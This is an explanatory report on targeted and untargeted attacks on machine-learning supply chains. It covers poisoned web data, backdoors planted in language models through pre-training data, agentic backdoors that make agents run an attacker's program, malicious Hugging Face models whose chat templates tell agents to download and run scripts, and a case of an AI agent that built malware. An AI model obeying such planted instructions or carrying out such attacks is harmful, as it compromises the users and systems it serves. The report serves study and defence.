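# Targeted and untargeted attacks on machine-learning supply chains, and how each is detected

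## What a machine-learning supply chain is, and what "targeted" means

A machine-learning supply chain is everything a developer takes from other people to build or run a model: training data, already trained models, software, hardware, contractors and hosted services. It has the weaknesses of an ordinary software supply chain, and it also depends heavily on data and trained models, which are harder to inspect than source code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the field's shared tools, models and datasets to a public well, since poison in them can spread to every product that uses them.

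An attacker who tampers with the supply chain can reach a developer without breaking into the developer's own systems. Some attackers tamper with a component that thousands of people share, while others target a single company.

### One model, from web page to customer

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer questions about claims. Instead of training a model itself, it pays a small software firm to build the chatbot from a general language model that a large laboratory has released. A cloud company then runs the chatbot. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application in generative AI.

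The laboratory begins with a great deal of text from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. Nobody can read that much, so anyone who can write on a public page can put something into the data, as can whoever compiles the dataset. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can change what later downloaders get from it. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, describes how attackers can also poison private data by altering the labels at outside services that developers hire to label their examples.

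Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves as the attacker wants. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical example in which researchers introduced malicious samples, at a rate of 8 per cent, into a dataset for predicting patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the recommended dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

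The next stage is pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns general patterns from all that text. People who could tamper with it include contributors to the software libraries, chip makers, the laboratory's own staff, and the cloud company if the laboratory rents its machines. They may not need to touch the data. Many training programs use dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack, undetectable by auditing the dataset, in which someone manipulates that randomness to lower the model's accuracy on chosen categories.

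Pre-training produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). Others can download a checkpoint and run it or train it further. The file that the insurer's software firm downloads from the laboratory is a checkpoint.

A checkpoint can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce the best-known example, from 2017, in which an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign has a yellow square on it. The yellow square is the trigger. In a language model, the trigger could be a word or phrase.

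The software firm then fine-tunes the checkpoint, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, in this case old conversations between the insurer and its customers. At this stage, the firm's employees could tamper with the training, as could the contractors who write example answers or rate the chatbot's replies. The firm also inherits any earlier tampering. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors in pre-trained models that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, so even a careful firm can still ship a compromised product.

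Packaging is a less obvious place to attack. The firm saves the model in a file for others to load, and whoever prepares, stores or transmits that file could change it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), official guidance on supply-chain risk, treats malicious code in the file separately from poisoned weights. Some common file formats can run code when a user opens them. Smith and Ingram recount the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. A file like that attacks the computer that loads it, even if the model inside performs well. Poisoned weights instead corrupt the model's answers, and a scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect them.

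The firm may also compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, for example by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself is the trigger, so the model behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, do not help with this. They let the firm confirm that its copy matches the one the laboratory published, but the Australian Signals Directorate points out that they do not detect changes made before publication.

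The last stage is hosting, in which the cloud company runs the model and sends back its answers. Someone inside that company, or an intruder, could swap the model, edit the replies or change the hidden instructions that precede each customer's question. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, advises users of such services to assess how likely the provider is to exploit its access at any phase. The insurer will find this hard to assess because it sees only the text the service returns.

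### Two meanings of "targeted"

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning mostly use "targeted" to describe inputs. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks along three axes, one of which is specificity. A Targeted attack makes a classifier fail on one particular instance and an Indiscriminate attack makes it fail on a broad class of instances, with a spectrum in between. Fifteen years later, Vassilev and colleagues use the term in the same way, defining a targeted poisoning attack in their glossary as one that changes the prediction "on a small number of targeted samples". Neither definition depends on whose model is attacked.

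In security more generally, "targeted" describes the victim. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in its catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, notes that attackers may limit themselves to "a desired victim set", or may distribute malicious software broadly and follow up only with specific victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, distinguishes targeted attacks from scalable ones by cost. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many users it hits, while a targeted attack takes effort for each user, so the targeted attacker has to look for victims who are worth more than average.

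An attack can be targeted in one of these senses and not in the other. An example is the dictionary attack that Barreno and colleagues tested on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's mail. The attacker sends emails containing a huge list of common words, and the filter trains on them as spam and learns to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. The researchers used training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which 1 per cent were attack emails. With a word list drawn from the Usenet discussion network, the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97 per cent to 47 per cent. They suggest that an unscrupulous business owner might jam a competitor's filter to stop it from receiving orders. A security analyst would call that attack targeted because its victim is one chosen firm, but Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy classes it as Indiscriminate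 because it makes the filter fail on a wide range of mail.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a real incident with the opposite combination. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal would misclassify that family. The attack was aimed at a narrow set of inputs, but anyone who relied on the service was a potential victim.

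Mixing up the two senses leads to bad inferences, especially about detection. Barreno and colleagues also tested a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter clearly worse on a set of test emails. It caught every dictionary email. Against a focused attack, which aims to block one specific future message, it removed only 7 per cent of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of that message's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed them all. They say this is probably because the test emails need not resemble the message under attack.

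This result is decent evidence that targeted attacks, in Barreno and colleagues' sense, are harder to detect. But both attacks in the experiment hit a single user's inbox, so the result is not direct evidence of whether an attack on one company is harder to detect than an attack on a thousand. From here on, "targeted" means aimed at a chosen victim, whether a developer, a provider or a customer.

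### Who receives the tampered component, and on whom does it act?

An attacker can target chosen victims either when a tampered component is delivered or when it acts. In selective delivery, only the chosen victims receive the malicious version. In selective activation, many people receive it, but it acts only on chosen victims or inputs.

| | It acts on everyone who has it | It acts only on chosen victims or inputs |
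|---|---|---|
| Every user receives it | A fake PyTorch component stole data from whoever installed it | A tampered ASUS update reached many computers and acted on a short list of them |
| Only chosen victims receive it | Attackers diverted selected Notepad++ users to a malicious update | A provider serves one customer a model with a backdoor (hypothetical) |

The clearest case involves PyTorch, a software framework that a large part of the field uses to build models. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch's nightly test builds. The standard installer preferred the public index, so it downloaded the malicious package, which then collected usernames, system settings and files from the user's home directory. No one has described the attacker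 selecting particular victims.

The right-hand column includes any backdoor with a trigger, whether or not the attacker has a victim in mind. If somebody poisons a public dataset so that a model reads stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, the backdoor acts only on certain inputs, but it could harm anyone who drives past such a sign. A backdoor attack is targeted when the trigger is specific to a particular victim, as it would be if the chatbot misbehaved only in conversations that mention the insurer by name. An attacker can also choose victims by hand after a broad attack. In the follow-up pattern that MITRE describes, the attacker distributes malicious software widely, then returns to a few of the machines it reached.

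The rows differ in who has evidence of the attack. In the top row, every user of the component has a malicious copy they could examine, including users it will never harm. In the bottom row, only the victims have one. If the provider runs the model on its own machines, even the victims may not have a copy.

### Detecting an attack and attributing it

Detecting an attack means establishing that tampering has taken place. Attribution means also establishing which component the attacker tampered with, who did it, for whom, and with what intent. Dwell time is the time between the start of an attack and its discovery.

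Suppose an employee notices that the insurer's chatbot has started to approve any claim that mentions a certain repair garage. The employee may suspect an attack but has not yet detected one, since models also fail in odd ways without any attacker. Even if further tests rule out an accident, the insurer still does not know whether the cause is planted web pages, a bribed contractor, an employee at the laboratory, a switched file or the cloud company, since any of these could have led to the same approvals.

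Poison forensics may provide part of the answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a form of root-cause analysis in which an investigator traces a working system's misbehaviour back to the malicious training examples after a poisoning attack has been detected. The investigator would need access to the training data, which the insurer does not have and the software firm has only in part. Even a completely successful investigation would identify only the examples, not who wrote them.

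It would also leave open whether the insurer was the intended victim or only the first of many to notice. That uncertainty affects the whole subject, because calling an attack targeted attributes an intention to the attacker. An attack on many companies may look targeted for a while if only one of them has reported it.

This report tests the claim that targeted attacks are harder both to detect and to attribute than untargeted ones. Either part of the claim could be true without the other. A short formula can express the part about detection, based on how many people receive the component and how likely each of them is to notice something wrong. Attribution depends much more on what investigators found in particular cases.

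## Poisoned public web data

Most large training sets begin as copies of the web, and anyone can add to the web by posting a comment, editing an encyclopedia or registering a domain. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can reliably get poisoned data into a particular dataset. Both are cheap and require little skill.

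### Buying expired domains

Split-view poisoning works because many image datasets are published only as an index of web addresses and captions. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all encourage maintainers to publish an index instead of the images. LAION-5B, an index with five billion entries, points to several hundred terabytes of images.

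When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it. An attacker can therefore search the dataset's public index for lapsed domains, cheaply buy those that hosted many images, and put poisoned images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives them. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the index, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. The attacker also doesn't need to guess when someone will download the dataset, since the poisoned images can stay in place for as long as the attacker keeps the domain.

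In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the ones for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were exposed too, because domains can lapse during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

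Poisoning a very small share of a dataset can be enough to do damage. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images with poisoned ones for each target. Each set of 1,000 was about 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The model then put six of ten chosen pictures in the wrong categories the researchers had picked for them. In a second test, a safety filter labelled about nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

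To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each one, logged incoming requests, and answered every image request with "not found". They received about 15 million requests a month, most of them irrelevant. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of a dataset's images on their domains and at least half of that address's requests to those domains were for that dataset. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met both criteria, and the researchers could have poisoned every one.

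"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found no sign that anyone had poisoned an image dataset by buying domains that host its images. The search looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), where the original images were available, one domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The search of LAION-400M found none, but it was weaker because it relied on numerical summaries of the original images and sampled only a few thousand of the four million domains where something had changed. It could have missed a small, careful attack.

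*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists on the website ArtStation uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data for future models. This was a public protest that anyone could see by looking at the pictures, so it is poor evidence about covert attacks.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, suits an attacker who can control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers regular snapshots of the encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely appear in a snapshot. The attacker therefore edits an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, and the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer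 soon reverts it on the live site.

The attacker therefore has to predict when the program will copy a given article. In 2022, English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the starting time, and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. This gives a simple estimate:

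predicted copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

The snapshots do not record when the program copied each article. But Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so Carlini and colleagues narrowed down the copying time by checking which edits appeared in the last snapshot. Allowing for error, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of when the program copies the article. Since about 32 per cent of reversions take longer than an hour, many such edits would survive long enough to be copied.

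"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages studied, reaching 25.3 per cent in one, partly because the snapshots of smaller Wikipedias are more predictable. The researchers made no edits, so these figures estimate the opportunity for an attack. They concede that bans and rate limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent.

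### What maintainers have changed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is the checksum, or hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the downloading program discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to *img2dataset*, the most popular downloading tool. *DataComp* (2023), a later index of 12.8 billion images, includes a hash for each image, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC also came out after the warning, but had no hashes.

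Hash checks are unpopular because they reject any image that a website has resized, cropped or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60 per cent of the images that remained. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". A hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image to match it.

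LAION-5B was taken down in December 2023 for a reason unrelated to poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that a researcher had found child sexual abuse material in it, and that a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024. The replacement is still a list of links, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of them no longer work. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores the images itself, which is safer because other people can change what is behind a link on the open web, but it has only 12 million images. It is hard to judge how much any of this matters for today's image generators because, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out, developers have become wary of disclosing their training data.

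To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50 per cent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so holding a snapshot for a day would let through about a fifth as much vandalism as holding it for five minutes. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

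Neither remedy helps if the poison was already there when the maintainer first copied the page and nobody noticed it.

### How many poisoned documents does a model need?

Earlier experiments on poisoned pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

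The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setup.

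Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

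The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its data was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. Their share of the largest model's training data was more than 20 times smaller, but the attack worked about as well. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the largest model's data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

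Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may roughly offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text. They saw a similar pattern with a second backdoor, which made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. The same held when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

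The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same few documents. That is fair for the models they tested, but it should be extended to others with care. The researchers chose gibberish as the harm to study because it can be measured without further training, but it is a mild one. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison. They did not put their pre-trained models through the safety training that a commercial model would receive. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories.

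### Getting the poison in, and making it worse

The follow-ups from 2026 used smaller models but made the attack more realistic. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web that supplies much of the text in large datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their poison into saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of these comments, and the filters for length, language and quality then passed 5.5 per cent of what was left. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

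0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which a program could do easily. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters. It may also make the attack look easier than it is, since some sites have bot protections that the researchers could not detect from saved pages.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this preserved about two-thirds of false claims written as normal prose but removed gibberish, so the documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment would probably not survive it.

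Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the largest model picked the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without it. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points, but smaller models kept more of the bias.

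In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent with command-line access to a computer download and run an attacker's program. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor stays useful long after training. The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data.

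The backdoor survived, and here the larger models were more vulnerable. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A request counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, which somewhat overstates the attack's reliability, though a deployed agent handles many requests. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes, worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model.

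Model size therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues planted a mild general preference, which later training can remove, while Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a specific cue that their clean training data never contradicted. The model sizes in the two experiments also barely overlap. Neither experiment is a reliable basis for predicting how a frontier model would behave.

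So far, it looks as if a few hundred documents could not plant a backdoor like this one. The 0.1 per cent in the main experiment corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, with about the same number of tokens in total. The comparison is imperfect because this run used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, which reached only 20 per cent even at the full 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows how well the file-path trigger would work with so few documents. Still, the figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours and should not be quoted as the number needed for a harmful one.

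### What can expose the attack

Strict filters are less effective against poisoning than they appear. The filters that Graf and colleagues studied removed about 94 per cent of pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93 per cent of pages with genuine comments. They measure page quality and are not designed to detect malicious content. Poison written as ordinary technical prose is even harder for them to detect.

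Comparing copies of public data is more promising, since many people hold versions from different dates. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as higher risk. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites at once. They relied on old copies of CC3M and LAION-400M in their own search for real attacks.

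Malicious changes to public web data are hard to find because so much of the data changes for innocent reasons. By one measure, 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within about five months of its release. An investigator with only a list of differences would have to find the malicious ones among all of those. Registration records show when a suspicious domain last changed hands, and Wikipedia's edit history preserves the time of every change. These records can establish when the tampering happened, but they are much less likely to reveal who paid for it or whom it was meant to hurt.

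If the poison gets through, standard tests of the finished model will probably miss it, because their questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on the standard set of clean command-line tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not have helped.

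The poison also does not noticeably degrade the model as a whole. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes how the damage to a model's performance on clean text grows as a power of the poisoned share of its training data. A backdoor can succeed at a share as small as 0.00016 per cent, at which this damage should be too slight to notice.

### How a public source can serve a targeted attack

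All of these attacks can reach anyone who trains on the data, but an attacker can still target particular victims, most simply through the choice of trigger. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the name "anthropic" as triggers. A developer anywhere could have trained on the poisoned text and released an agent that behaved well for nearly everyone but ran the attacker's program on one company's machines. Only people who worked with such paths would be likely to discover this selective activation by accident.

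An attacker can also choose data that a particular group depends on. Graf and colleagues note that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as some open projects do, make it easier to design poison that passes those filters. They add that saturating the web with poison may take less effort in a language with few speakers online, which would put developers of models for that language at greater risk.

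Selective delivery would be harder to notice, and it seems possible based on Carlini and colleagues' logs. Most people downloaded a dataset in the order of its index. Since that order is random, a visitor who requests images from several unrelated domains in exactly that order is almost certainly downloading the dataset. The logs also recorded the time of each request, a code for the visitor's internet address and the name of the downloading software. With these details, the researchers could identify several dozen separate downloads of Conceptual 12M.

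Judging from the logs, the owner of those domains could in principle send poisoned images to one downloader and harmless ones to everybody else. The researchers did not test this, since they sent everyone the same "not found" reply. The attacker would also have to know the intended victim's internet address, which is difficult if the victim downloads through rented cloud machines. Some of the downloaders in the logs switched addresses partway through.

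If the attack worked, only the victim would have a poisoned copy. The victim could prevent this by checking its copy against the maintainer's list of hashes, provided the maintainer gave everyone the same list (a condition called non-equivocation). A laboratory that crawls the web itself has no published list to check against.

Websites can recognise crawlers even more easily than downloaders, because AI companies' crawlers normally announce their names and many companies publish the addresses their crawlers use. A site can then show crawlers a different page, which is called cloaking. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated cloaking on AI agents that browse for users. A test site served the agents a page with malicious instructions that human visitors never saw, and agents running on models from three companies all followed the instructions.

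To find out how common cloaking is, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared what 4,705 popular websites served to different visitors in October 2026. They requested each page under 15 names, changing almost nothing else, and mixed in several requests from an ordinary Chrome browser to see how much the page varied anyway. This precaution mattered. A plain comparison of two browser visits found a difference on 7.2 per cent of sites, about as many as for the AI names. After correcting for such variation, they got these results:

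| Name given by the visitor | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser (baseline) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Sites often refuse AI visitors but rarely alter the pages they serve them. Most of the alteration isn't specific to AI, since the unknown bot encountered nearly as much and Googlebot encountered more. Checking by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, showed AI visitors a bank's sponsored text. None of this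 looks like an attempt to plant a backdoor.

The survey would have missed a careful attacker, because Chen and colleagues could copy a crawler's name but not its internet address, which many sites check. They had Anthropic's real page-fetching tool request 180 pages that had been blocked for their imitation of it, and it received 77 per cent of them. A site could use the same check to serve a poisoned page only to one company's real crawler, and the imitation would have received the harmless version. Chen and colleagues advise companies whose AI answers questions from web pages to fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the AI's copy. A laboratory could do the same with a sample of its training crawl.

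## Poisoned models on public download sites

Most developers download a language model that is already trained, often from Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. Uploading a poisoned model gives an attacker more control than poisoning web pages, because the attacker supplies the whole model and can test it before publishing it.

People use "poisoned model" both for a file that carries malicious code and for a model whose weights contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners against malicious code and treats backdoors as a separate, subtler problem.

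File scanners can find malicious code by searching a file for byte patterns from known malware, or for calls to functions that no model needs, such as one that runs a system command. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a scanner can read those instructions without running them. These scanners can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights are numbers, as in any other model, and none of them is malicious on its own.

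### Malicious code in the download

Scanners also miss a fair amount of malicious code. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models, found by the security firm ReversingLabs in February 2025, that gave an attacker remote access to any computer that loaded them. The attackers had compressed the pickle files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner missed them. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a fake copy of the model Qwen2 that had no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a connection to the attacker's server. After three days online, it had been downloaded 108 times and none of the site's scanners had flagged it, though some had not yet run.

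A fake OpenAI release had a much larger apparent reach. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May 2026 and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers imitated the name of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model, copied its description almost word for word, and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software to Windows machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository reached first place on the site's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers probably inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so nobody knows how many people ran the script. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar script.

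ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog traced a fake Llama model, uploaded on 24 November 2026, to an AI agent running on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Investigators rarely get this much evidence about who is behind an attack, and they had it here only because the agent leaked its own credentials by mistake.

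### Five models found in November 2026

Two days later, the malware-research project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (Düzgün, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

All five were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file starts with a list of where each block of weights is, and the programs that run the model read only those blocks, so they ignore anything after the last one. The file also contains a chat template, a short program that combines the user's message with any standing instructions into the text the model receives, which the user does not see.

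An account called Mir2k exploited both features. It added a complete Windows program after the weights in each of two models, a remote-access trojan that could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

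ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded models that contained a trojan. Their chat templates were clean, so nothing in the files could start it. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones containing a hidden instruction that made the model begin every answer with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into the Windows command shell would extract the trojan from the model file and run it. Earlier downloads contained the trojan but not the instruction, so a review of their templates would have found nothing harmful.

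The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small model and hid no program in them. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction directing any AI agent with shell access to download and run a script.

The number of infected computers is probably well below 2,428, so the word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and loading the files did no harm by itself. In the Mir2k case the user had to paste the command, and in the timdedid case the user had to have allowed an agent to run commands.

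Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert about these files, but Malspark found them with simple checks. Its tool works out from the start of the file where the weights should end, looks for anything after that point, and checks the chat template for suspicious instructions. Once a hiding place like this is known, a program can check every public model for it. Safetensors, a rival format, prevents anyone from hiding data after the weights because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra bytes. But models in that format also have chat templates, which can still contain malicious instructions.

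Neither account has a known link to an established criminal group. One of the few clues to Mir2k's identity is the French text in its template. Both accounts advertised "uncensored" models, meaning models with their safety restrictions removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 such models in July, so a few more would have attracted little attention. The bait appealed to users who wanted unrestricted models, but nothing suggests that the attackers targeted particular people.

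### A clean model with altered wrapper files

Chat-template attacks do not fit neatly into either category, because the weights are clean and the template may contain nothing that a malware scanner would recognise. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied a related attack that splits the malicious logic between two text files: a wrapper script, which prepares prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file, which holds the wrapper's settings.

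The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and stores two short codes in the configuration file. One code is computed from the marker with a secret key, and the other from the wrapper's text. When the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both codes and alters the model's answer only if

(code from marker and key = first stored code) AND (code from wrapper text = second stored code)

An auditor who reads only the configuration file finds two meaningless strings. The researchers tested the attack with 15 models, using harmless alterations such as a banner above the answer. The condition worked as designed every time, which is unsurprising because the wrapper checks it outside the model, so the choice of model hardly matters.

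On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases without a defence, and in 68 to 82 per cent with one of four defences. The figures with a defence warrant some caution, because one of the defences should have had no effect. It was a digital signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or its settings, yet it appeared to reduce the attack's success on one model from 98 to 75 per cent. Signing the complete bundle blocks the attack if someone else alters the files after the developer signs them, but not if the attacker is the one who signs them.

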